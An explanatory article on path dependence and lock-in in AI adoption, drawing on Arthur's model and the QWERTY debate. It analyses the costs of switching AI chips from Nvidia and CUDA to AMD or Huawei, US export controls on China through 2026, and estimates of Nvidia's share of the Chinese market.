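# Path dependence in AI adoption: how chip exports, open-weight releases and national AI platforms become hard to reverse

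## What makes a technology choice hard to reverse?

Path dependence in AI adoption is the tendency of early decisions about AI to shape later ones. A government that buys its AI chips from one country, or a company that builds its products on one family of models, may find a few years later that switching costs far more than choosing differently at the start would have, or that switching is fairly easy. Economists have argued since the 1980s about which to expect, mostly using typewriters, railways and video recorders as examples. People who now debate chip exports or national AI platforms borrow most of their ideas from that argument.

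An AI service rests on several layers of equipment and software, which the industry calls the AI stack. The bottom layer is energy, followed by AI chips, the processors that train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. Next come the data centres that house the chips and the cloud companies that rent out computing power, then the models, and finally the applications. Engineers build each layer to fit the one below. Much AI software, for instance, runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a buyer who changes chips may have to change code as well. The layers also age at different speeds. A chip becomes outdated within several years, while a data-centre building can serve for decades.

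Path dependence means that earlier choices or events change which later outcomes are likely or affordable. The economic historian Paul David popularized the idea. His *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) stressed that the decisive events may be far in the past and may owe more to chance than to anything systematic. He later gave a stricter test in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), which excludes random processes that settle into the same long-run pattern whatever happens along the way. Mathematicians call these processes ergodic. A process with two or more possible resting places passes the test, because events along the way determine which one it reaches.

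Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence in which switching to an alternative would cost a user more than they would gain from it. The switching cost is everything the user must spend or lose to change suppliers or technologies, including new equipment, retraining, rewritten software and work disrupted during the move. For example, a firm is locked in if a rival product would bring it 30 more in value than its current one but switching would cost 50. It is no longer locked in if the switching cost falls below 30 or the rival improves enough to bring more than 50 in added value. Lock-in in this sense does not imply that the firm made a mistake, and much of the academic dispute is about that point.

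### Why a lead can feed on itself

Some technologies become more attractive as more people use them. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It has several sources, which often work together.

- **Scale.** A steelmaker spreads the fixed cost of its furnaces over more tons, so each extra ton comes cheaper.
- **Learning by using.** Engineers built up experience with the light-water nuclear reactor, a design that began in submarines, and that experience kept it the sensible choice for new power stations even though other designs might have done better with equal development. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reports this case in his survey of the subject for the site EH.net.
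- **Network effects.** A fax machine is worth more to its owner when more offices have one. Mobile-phone standards and internet protocols spread with the same help.
- **Complementary products.** Programmers wrote for DOS because many people had DOS computers, and the programs gave more people a reason to buy one.
- **Expectations.** Makers and distributors of video recorders moved to the VHS format in the late 1970s partly because they saw others doing so and concluded that it would win.

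Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power gets dearer as it spreads, because builders use up the good dam sites first.

Durability also keeps old choices in place, but its effect is weak by itself. A firm goes on using an obsolete machine it has already paid for, and the effect ends when the machine wears out. The need for parts to fit together can outlast the machine. No track or rolling stock from the 1830s is still in service, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that George Stephenson carried over from a coal tramway near Newcastle. As Puffert explains, track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to match whatever is still in use.

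### Arthur's model

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, developed the standard model of this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each makes a permanent choice on arrival. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. An outside observer knows all their preferences but not the order in which they will arrive.

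Each adopter receives a base payoff plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology. The page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* writes the payoffs as follows, where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen A and B:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

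An S-type therefore chooses A over B when a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B, which happens when A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s.

For example, suppose an S-type values B at 10 more than A before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The S-type is indifferent when A leads by 20 adopters, the threshold given by 10 divided by 0.5. At a lead of 21, A is worth 0.5 more to her than B, so she chooses it despite her own preference for B. R-types preferred A anyway, so from then on every newcomer chooses A and its lead can only grow.

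If the R-types now have mirror-image tastes and an indifferent adopter follows her own preference, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses, until either technology is 21 ahead. By the standard arithmetic of random walks, this takes 441 arrivals on average from an even start, and each technology is equally likely to take the whole market. If A begins ten adopters ahead, its chance rises to 31 in 42, about 74 per cent. Even in a market of thousands, an early lead of ten customers therefore matters a good deal.

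The larger A's lead, the more B's backer must pay to reverse it. At a lead of 100, A offers an S-type 50 in adoption benefits, while her preference for B is worth 10, so winning her back takes a subsidy of just over 40. A subsidy of 5 would have been enough at any lead below 30, but has no effect at 100. Paying only the S-types stops the lead from growing but doesn't shrink it, because the R-types still choose A. To shrink it, B's backer must also pay the R-types, starting at 60 each. With these numbers, bringing the lead down to 20 costs about 2,400 from 100 and nearly 10,000 from 200, so letting the lead double before acting roughly quadruples the cost.

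Arthur similarly argued that small subsidies to the excluded technology achieve nothing after lock-in, while very large ones may shift the market to it and drive out the technology that had been winning. He also showed that knowing everybody's tastes and costs is not enough to predict the winner, and that the winner need not be the better technology. When returns diminish instead, the two technologies share the market in his model, and the effects of small accidents average out.

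The result depends on assumptions that may not hold in real markets. Arthur's adopters cannot wait, though real buyers can benefit from waiting. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody cuts prices or advertises. The benefits also keep growing with each extra adopter. Arthur relaxed this last assumption and found that both technologies can survive if the benefits level off. Both can also survive when users have very different needs. In cotton spinning, the mule could handle a wider range of cotton than the more efficient ring frame, and mills with access to different grades of cotton kept both machines in use into the 1920s.

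### QWERTY and its critics

David's example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop the typebars from jamming, and the gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were not many more than 5,000 typewriters with the QWERTY layout in the United States. Rival makers had by then found ways around the jamming, and some sold a keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words.

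Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it from the start to Remington's keyboard. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival designs began offering QWERTY as well. David gave three reasons QWERTY became locked in: typists' skills had to match their machines, the whole system got cheaper to use as it spread, and nobody could recover an investment in training. He also noticed an asymmetry that applies well beyond typewriters. Changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

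David also called QWERTY "the wrong system", citing wartime US Navy experiments that supposedly showed that retraining typists on the keyboard August Dvorak designed in the 1930s would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the record in *The Fable of the Keys* and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) retells the story for general readers and criticises the Navy study. In that study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards gained 75 per cent in speed, while eighteen retrained on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the investigators compared first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent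 on his keyboard, ran the experiment himself, according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University.

Strong's own trial, for the General Services Administration in the 1950s, found the opposite. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. When they trained further alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of switching.

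Liebowitz and Margolis's reply has gaps too. Puffert points out that they never dealt with David's mechanism, the typing schools that taught touch typing only on QWERTY. They argued that rival makers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did in the years that mattered. The keyboards may also not be quite equal. West, in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, timed eight experienced typists on common pairs of letters and found Dvorak 4.0 per cent better. Donald Norman, an ergonomics expert cited by Puffert, puts the gap at about 10 per cent. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues instead that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient answers to the problems of their day. Most likely, a beginner would do slightly better on Dvorak, but a trained typist has no good reason to switch. Computer users'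 behaviour supports this, since hardly anyone changes the layout even though software lets them do it for free.

Liebowitz and Margolis also criticized the theory. Arthur had offered a second example in which technology A pays the first adopter 10 and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B pays the first adopter 4 and gains 3. Everyone takes A because it pays the next adopter more, and a large market ends up worse off than it would have been with B. Over 100 adoptions, the payoffs total 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, which does not match the table of payoffs). But if somebody owns B, the owner can afford to sell below cost at the start, outbid A for the early adopters and recover the money later. The worse outcome lasts only if buyers consider just their own next payoff and nobody who knows better can profit from that knowledge.

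In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sorted path dependence into three degrees by the harm it implies:

- **First-degree path dependence** does no harm. Two video formats are equally good, chance picks one, and people are as well off as they would have been with the other.
- **Second-degree path dependence** is regret without fault. People choose sensibly on what they know and later learn that another choice would have served them better.
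- **Third-degree path dependence** is an avoidable mistake. A better course was knowable and worth its cost, and the market still missed it.

In their view, only avoidable mistakes count against markets. They called such cases rare and said that nobody had convincingly documented one. VHS, another common example, did not qualify. It beat Sony's Betamax, which had gone on sale first, largely because its tapes ran longer.

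The best candidate since then may be the small, antiquated wagons in which British railways hauled coal until the middle of the twentieth century. Research by Peter Scott, which Puffert summarises, found that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and yielded a social return of about 24 per cent a year. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries. Collieries and other private owners held most of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the coal and rail industries. Whether this was an avoidable mistake depends on the cost of changing the law sooner, which Scott did not estimate.

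Neither side of the dispute denies that increasing returns exist or that early choices can last for generations. Liebowitz and Margolis did show that a technology's continued use by everyone does not prove that it is bad, or that a government could have picked a better one. David wrote in 2000 that inefficiency had never been his main interest and that path dependence and market failure are separate things. But Liebowitz and Margolis's argument relies on people who can foresee the payoffs, and with a new technology often nobody can. Railway builders in the 1830s did not know that their local lines would one day need to join up, and they could not have learned it through rational bargaining. AI in 2026 is more like early railways than a mature market in this respect, so we should expect the most common form of path dependence to be regret without fault, where people regret a choice that was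 reasonable given what they knew.

### Physical, economic and political obstacles

Saying that a choice is hard to reverse can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Some choices are physically irreversible. When a company releases an open-weight model, anyone may download its trained parameters (the weights) and run the model under a licence. Once others have downloaded the weights, no payment or court order will reliably bring back every copy. The company cannot undo the model's availability, although people may stop using it the following month if something better appears.

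A technology choice is *economically* irreversible when switching would cost too much. Spain could convert its broad-gauge railways to its neighbours' gauge, and the difference has become more costly as its economy has merged into Europe's, but the estimated price of 5 billion US dollars has deterred it. The cost of switching falls when equipment needs replacing anyway or when somebody invents a cheap adapter, and it rises with every user who joins.

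A choice is *politically* hard to reverse when people who benefit from it, or institutions that grew up around it, defend it. The coal wagons are a clear example because their owners' legal right to compensation made scrapping them more expensive for the railways than for the country. Sometimes the obstacle is deliberate. Liebowitz and Margolis cite the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that politicians may make an arrangement hard to change so that their successors cannot easily undo it. Subsidizing a rival technology does little to overcome political resistance, so somebody has to change the law or buy out those who would lose.

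The same project can face more than one of these obstacles. A national AI platform is a government-backed combination of computing power, models and services for one country or region. It may run on chips that will be scrap in a few years and software that would be expensive to rewrite, and the ministry in charge may depend on the platform for its budget.

### Why dependence gives a supplier leverage

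Even a lock-in that economists would call harmless changes who has power over whom. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) traced that power to a country's ability to interrupt trade that its partner needs more than it does. The partner is more vulnerable the more it gains from the trade and the slower and more painful it would be to find another supplier or market (its switching cost). It is also more vulnerable when more of its people depend on the trade for their living, because they will lobby to keep it. Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s, which bought farm exports from the small countries of south-eastern Europe at prices they could not get elsewhere. This trade was a large part of their economies but a small part of Germany's.

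Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Global networks in finance and communications tend to grow around a few hubs, for much the same reasons that Arthur's adopters converge on one technology. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that carries payment messages between banks, has been used for both. The United States drew on its records to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions law. The state also needs laws and agencies able to use the hub, and each use gives other countries a reason to build a way around it. How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on what the supplier was selling. A bank that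 loses a messaging service is affected the same day, while a buyer of durable equipment keeps what has already arrived and feels the loss as it wears out.

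## How does buying a country's AI chips tie the buyer to it?

*Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, a 2025 article from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares AI chips to generators, because a manufacturer can't control what the owner powers with a generator once it is running. The buyer is tied to the chip maker by what it builds around the chips. Much of this fits only that maker's design, so the buyer has to redo it before it can buy its next batch from another maker.

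A buyer can also switch chipmakers and still depend on the same country, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American. Most published measurements of switching concern moves from Nvidia to AMD. Such a move helps the buyer bargain with Nvidia but leaves it subject to US export rules. A buyer that wants to leave American chips altogether will mostly be looking at Chinese ones, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has with Huawei's.

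### What has to change with the chip

The lowest level of software consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers write them to suit the chip's design. Nvidia's chips handle threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can leave part of an AMD chip idle. AMD's MI350X also spreads its work over eight smaller dies, which have to coordinate whenever thousands of threads update the same counter. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* that the MI350X ran kernels with these shared updates more than ten times slower than Nvidia's B200. They remedied this by adding up the results within each block of threads first and updating the shared counter once per block.

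*KernelEvolve* (Meta, 2025) reports that tuning one kernel for one type of chip takes two to eight weeks of expert work, and Meta's advertising systems need thousands of variants. A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one, because it can force Meta to change how it runs a model or delay the launch. The advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their data, and if one of these has no kernel for the new chip, Meta must either prepare the data on separate servers or wait. For one production model, using separate servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

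CUDA gives programmers tools for writing kernels and large libraries of ready-made ones, which Nvidia has refined for nearly two decades. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, includes a translator that converts CUDA code into AMD's language, HIP. AMD advertises that most migrations need no code changes. Zhang and colleagues agree that most translated programs run with little manual effort, but getting them to run fast is much harder. Even after they tuned the code, matrix multiplications took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on AMD's MI350X as on Nvidia's B200, partly because the AMD chip has no hardware for one number format and partly because Nvidia's library is more mature.

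The links between chips matter most in training, when many chips constantly exchange results. Nvidia connects the chips in a server through a switch, so any group of them gets full bandwidth. AMD's MI300X has a separate link to each of its seven neighbours. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) gives the bandwidth per chip as (n − 1) × 64 gigabytes a second, where n is the number of chips taking part, so each chip gets 448 in a group of eight and 64 in a pair. Most AI software assumes a switch, so the researchers arranged the work in groups that filled a whole server. Meta's engineers had a related problem with a protocol that sent data in 128-byte units, which AMD's hardware splits in two. A 64-byte version doubled the speed of two common operations. With this and other changes, communication speed rose from half that of Nvidia's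 library to within 10–15 per cent of it.

A buyer also needs software that finds faulty chips and shows engineers where their programs spend time. AMD's monitoring initially lagged behind Nvidia's, and Meta had to fill the gaps. The hardest fault to catch was silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without crashing. Meta wrote a test that compares results from the chips in a server and takes the server out of use if one chip's result differs from the rest. When used to check new servers, the test caught more than twice as much corruption as the vendor's own tool. The rate of failed training runs has more than halved from its peak, but it is still approaching the rate for Meta's Nvidia chips.

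Engineers, like David's typists, have skills that fit their equipment. An engineer who learned on Nvidia's recent chips may be used to overlapping memory transfers in four to seven stages, but about two stages work better on the MI350X. Retraining means replacing many such habits, which takes working time on the new chips as well as a course.

The data center building is less of an obstacle to switching suppliers. Meta runs Nvidia's B200, at 750 watts per chip, and AMD's MI350X, at 1,000 watts, on the same air-cooled platform. But AMD's closely related MI355X draws 1,400 watts and needs liquid cooling, which the operator of an air-cooled hall would have to install first. Whether a chip suits the building therefore depends more on the model than on who made it.

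### How far portable software goes

A portability layer lets the same AI program run on chips from different makers. The best-known is PyTorch, in which programmers describe a model in Python and the software chooses the kernels. A model written purely in PyTorch is easy to move between chips, but it may run slowly. Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025), in *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, studied attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. A plain PyTorch version has 29 lines and runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips, but it was 6 to 13 times slower than the hand-tuned libraries. The Nvidia library has nearly 70,000 lines, and engineers had to change more than 40 per cent of it by hand to get top speed on an AMD chip.

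Triton, an open-source language for writing kernels, narrows the gap. Its compiler turns one program into code for several makers' chips, and a search program can then look for the best settings on each. The same IBM researchers wrote an attention kernel of about 1,100 lines in Triton and allowed up to 24 hours of searching per chip. On an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI250, it ran at 0.78 to 2.3 times the speed of the hand-tuned libraries. The same code worked on both chips, but each needed its own settings. Settings that were best on one chip fell at least 20 per cent short of the best speed on the other, reached only 7 per cent of it in the worst case, and sometimes did not run at all. Only 7 of the 57 Triton kernels in vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users, included the search.

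*The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025), a later IBM paper, describes a Triton kernel for vLLM that at first reached 19.7 per cent of the performance of the best Nvidia library on an H100. After a redesign, it reached between 98.6 and 105.9 per cent in a test with a small Llama model answering one request at a time. vLLM now uses this kernel by default on AMD chips, and vLLM also runs on chips from Amazon, Google and IBM. A buyer who only wants to run a common open-weight model therefore has little code left to rewrite when switching chips.

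Code that trains a model is harder to move than code that runs a finished one. Training keeps many chips in lockstep, so one slow link holds up all of them. It also needs extra kernels, which work backwards through the model to calculate corrections and then apply them. Engineers can tune a finished model for its one job, but a training team runs too many trial versions to tune each one. Meta has run finished models on AMD chips since 2024 and has deployed hundreds of thousands of them, but the MI350X is the first AMD chip it has used for large-scale production training.

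New code is becoming more portable. The KernelEvolve team report that Meta now has over 8,000 kernels in Triton, more than it has in CUDA. But portable tools can still favour Nvidia. PyTorch's automatic kernel generator relies on rules that its developers spent years refining on Nvidia chips. Zhang and colleagues found that, even after their improvements, its kernels for a small language model were 30 per cent slower on AMD's MI350X than on Nvidia's B200.

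### What switching has taken in practice

The best measurement of a large move comes from Meta, where Zhang and colleagues compared ten production models on equal numbers of AMD MI350X and Nvidia B200 chips. On average, the models trained on AMD's chips at 101 per cent of their speed on Nvidia's, and individual models ranged from 82 to 130 per cent. Reaching those speeds took tuning as well as translating the code, and the tuning made training up to 1.5 times faster than the direct port. Part of that gain came from changing the training process to use the AMD chip's larger memory, which is 288 gigabytes against 180 for Nvidia's.

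There are reasons to be cautious about the average. The models recommend posts and advertisements, and Meta has not yet published comparable detail for language models. Meta also caps its B200s at 750 watts, below the standard 1,000. AMD's own staff took part in the work, which was a large enough effort that the paper has 58 authors. Few buyers could assemble such a team, but they can use some of its work because Meta and AMD added their improvements to the public versions of PyTorch, Triton and ROCm.

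Zyphra, a smaller company, worked with IBM and AMD to train a language model, ZAYA1, entirely on AMD chips and networking, without Nvidia hardware. The model has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 760 million are active at a time, and Anthony and colleagues rate it as comparable to Google's Gemma3-12B. The team had to adapt the training framework, write new kernels and build their own tools for recovering from faults. They also chose the model's dimensions to suit AMD's MI300X, which shows that a model's design can favour one maker's chips.

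AI systems that write code could make it much easier to move software between chips, though the evidence is mixed. Zuhair, in *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA's CUDA Backend*, reported a port from CUDA to ROCm in half an hour but doubted that the method would work for complex kernels. When GPT-5 translated PyTorch operations into HIP for *AMDKernelVault* (2026), 75.5 per cent of the results compiled but only 24 per cent were correct.

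Results improve much more when the system can run its code and fix the errors. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write 110 PyTorch operations in Triton for chips from six makers, including Nvidia and the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Opus 4.6 got 39 per cent right on Nvidia in a single attempt. Working as an agent with feedback, it got 92 per cent right on Nvidia and between 83 and 96 per cent across the six. The other makers' chips needed 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and up to twice the time, 18 hours compared with nine on Nvidia. The added time and tokens are small compared with weeks of expert work.

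But some systems did worse on a different chip. The AutoKernel agent, using the model GLM-5.0, fell from 87 per cent on Nvidia to 25 per cent on Iluvatar CoreX, whose compiler sometimes hung or crashed and lacked features that some operations needed. On one anonymous platform, Opus 4.6's kernels were mostly correct but ran at less than a fifth of the existing versions' speed. The operations tested were also simpler than much production code.

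Meta reports better results from agents that can draw on its engineers' tuning knowledge. The agents succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the dozens of production kernels that Zhang and colleagues tried, in about a tenth of the usual development time. These are Meta's claims about its own tools, but newer models already outperform the ones in these tests, so rewriting kernels will probably keep getting easier. Agents help less with faulty hardware, slow links or unsuitable cooling.

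The largest buyers have shown that it is possible to leave Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software. By September 2025, according to CNAS, Google was training its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, and Anthropic had shifted most of its computing from Nvidia to other chips, mainly Amazon's Trainium, with some TPUs. CNAS concludes that Chinese laboratories could do the same, but Google and Anthropic buy on a scale that makes a large software effort worthwhile. If rewriting the software costs $50 million, it adds 5 per cent to the price of a $1 billion cluster and doubles the price of a $50 million one. A small buyer running standard models through vLLM avoids most of that cost. The tie is probably strongest for buyers in between, such as a national laboratory with its own CUDA training code and no large engineering staff.

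### How chip lifetimes limit the tie

Chips usually become uncompetitive before they stop working. Zang and colleagues still used the A100, released in 2020, for their Nvidia tests in 2026, when far better chips were on sale. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire said Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as the H100, released three years earlier. That is an improvement of nearly 60 per cent a year, although a newer chip may also cost more and use more electricity. Nvidia has also gone from releasing a new generation every two years to releasing one every year. An owner can keep using old chips, but their work becomes less valuable relative to that of the newer chips a competitor can buy.

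Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, contrasts AI chips with the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s, which stayed useful after many of those companies went bankrupt. The data centre that houses the chips is more like the fibre.

Switching is worthwhile for a buyer when the yearly gain, multiplied by the years of use, exceeds the combined cost of rewriting software, retraining staff and giving up the unused value of the old chips. The money spent on the old chips is gone either way, but their unused value still counts because a buyer who switches early pays again for computing power it already had.

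In this example with invented figures, a cluster costs $1 billion, and its owner writes it off evenly over five years and cannot resell it. Rewriting the software for new chips costs $50 million, and those chips will be used for five years. The example leaves out the cost of retraining.

| When the owner switches | Unused value of old chips | With rewriting | Yearly gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
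| After one year | $800 million | $850 million | over $170 million |
| After four years | $200 million | $250 million | over $50 million |
| After five years | $0 | $50 million | over $10 million |

Even an owner who passes this test may do better to wait. Suppose the rival's chips would bring a gain of $180 million a year. Switching after one year would then be barely profitable. Waiting until the end of the fifth year would give up four years of gains, worth $720 million, but avoid wasting $800 million in unused chips. With these figures, switching early beats waiting only if the gain exceeds $200 million a year, the amount the owner writes off each year.

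Rapid progress in chips weakens this reason to wait. If new chips do the same work at half the price, replacing four years of computing power costs $400 million instead of $800 million. But the present supplier also sells new chips, and moving to those requires less rewriting of software. The gain from changing makers is therefore the rival's advantage over the supplier's latest chips, which may be much smaller than its advantage over the chips the buyer already owns.

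A buyer can therefore leave most easily when its chips are due for replacement, but staying with the same maker also costs money then. According to the KernelEvolve paper, new generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and invalidate much of the earlier tuning. Ringlein and colleagues point out that developers needed over a year to adapt the main attention library to Nvidia's own Hopper generation. If staying would cost $20 million in new tuning, the extra cost of leaving in the example is $30 million, not $50 million.

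A buyer mostly carries over its CUDA code, monitoring tools and engineers' experience to the next generation of chips. These make the same maker the easier choice again, more so if the buyer keeps adding to them. The building, the power supply and any code in PyTorch or Triton carry over too, but they can serve another maker's chips with some adjustment. A buyer that replaces a fifth of its chips each year never has them all expire at once. It can still switch makers gradually, because separate clusters can use different chips, but it has to maintain software for both makers' chips until the last of the old ones is gone.

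## Have export controls weakened China's dependence on American chips?

China is the largest test so far of whether a buyer can stop using American AI chips. Its dependence has clearly fallen as measured by new purchases, since Nvidia sells a much smaller share of the country's AI chips than it did in 2022. But Chinese laboratories are still short of computing power, and some buyers pay well above the normal price for smuggled Nvidia servers. China's government had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before the United States restricted their export, so it is unclear how much of the change the restrictions caused.

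### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, the United States placed export controls on advanced chips for China. Export controls require a government licence before a product or technology can go to certain countries or users. Nvidia designed new chips that fell just below the performance limits, and in 2023 Washington tightened the limits to cover them. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the new rules also covered countries in the Middle East and the overseas operations of companies based in China.

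Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which it slowed down to stay within the rules. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that was far better than many Americans had expected from a Chinese company, and the Commerce Department responded by restricting the H20 as well. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion. In July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang met President Trump, the company said it would get licences after all, as Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recounts. CNAS adds that the government required 15 per cent of the revenue in return.

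Trump went further in December 2025 and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably stronger chip. Under a January 2026 rule, Washington began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers bought, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country. By May the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House committee released.

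Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. It had already used energy-efficiency rules to discourage the use of some American chips and had publicly warned about their security. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

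Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of chips and equipment from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped. She gave no reason, but a day earlier Washington had issued new rules, which also limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries. Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had resigned a week earlier. IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'* reports that he was back in his post by 23 November, but no new shipments to China had been reported by 4 December.

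### Two cases about selling

People who favour chip sales to China want Chinese developers to stay "addicted to the American technology stack", a phrase CNAS quotes. Their reasoning is similar to Arthur's about competing technologies. Every engineer who writes for CUDA adds to the software that makes Nvidia's chips attractive to the next buyer, and engineers who move to Huawei do the same for its chips. Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an April 2026 interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 rule on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

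Brookings adds that a ban gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to compete for. Huawei was already investing in AI chips, but it has more reason to invest when its main competitor cannot sell. Brookings also notes that Huawei sells phones, car electronics and factory equipment across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, where buyers may prefer data-centre chips that work well with devices they already own. That preference matters little while American chips are much better, but it could decide sales if Huawei's become nearly as good. Brookings therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones.

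CNAS accepts that CUDA ties users to Nvidia but expects the tie to be temporary, because Beijing is paying to replace American chips whatever Washington lets companies sell. On this view, exports give China more computing power in the meantime and change little else. CNAS would rather American companies rent out computing power or sell models and applications, which they can withdraw later.

The Center for China Analysis at the Asia Society published a harsher version of this case in early 2026. China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so the controls did not create that ambition. The article argues that the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse hardware during a critical period. It also warns that each Nvidia chip sold to a Chinese laboratory frees a Huawei chip for export to a third country. The article criticises Paul Triolo,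 who is also at the Asia Society, for wanting to return roughly to the rules in place before 2022.

The case for selling American chips to China relies on two claims, that CUDA is hard to leave and that a ban would move its users to Huawei. These can both be true if leaving is a one-off expense that a company would not choose to pay but a ban can force on it. Suppose that Nvidia's chips are worth $40 million more than Huawei's to a Chinese laboratory over the life of a cluster, and that rewriting its software for Huawei would cost $50 million. The laboratory stays with Nvidia until a ban forces it to switch. When the ban ends, updating its CUDA code would cost $15 million, so it returns to Nvidia if the advantage is still $40 million. If the advantage has shrunk to $10 million, it stays with Huawei, although without the ban it would have stayed with Nvidia.

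Nvidia is most likely to lose customers permanently if Huawei catches up during a ban. The effect of a ban also depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei already sells every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales to China add to the country's computing power without taking customers from Huawei.

### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the controls at about 95 per cent, in remarks quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *China*. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated the share at 66 per cent for 2024 and forecast 8 per cent for 2026, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* explains that the 8 per cent forecast assumed the H200 would stay banned, and that Bernstein expected 30–35 per cent if Washington allowed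 the chip. People often repeat the 8 per cent figure without this condition.

IDC, a market research firm, counts chips instead of money and has found a slower decline. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for early 2026.

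| | Bernstein, by value | IDC, by number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nvidia 66% | |
| 2025 | Nvidia 40%, Huawei 40% | Nvidia 55%, Huawei 20% |
| 2026 | Nvidia 8%, Huawei about 50% (forecast) | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% (first half) |

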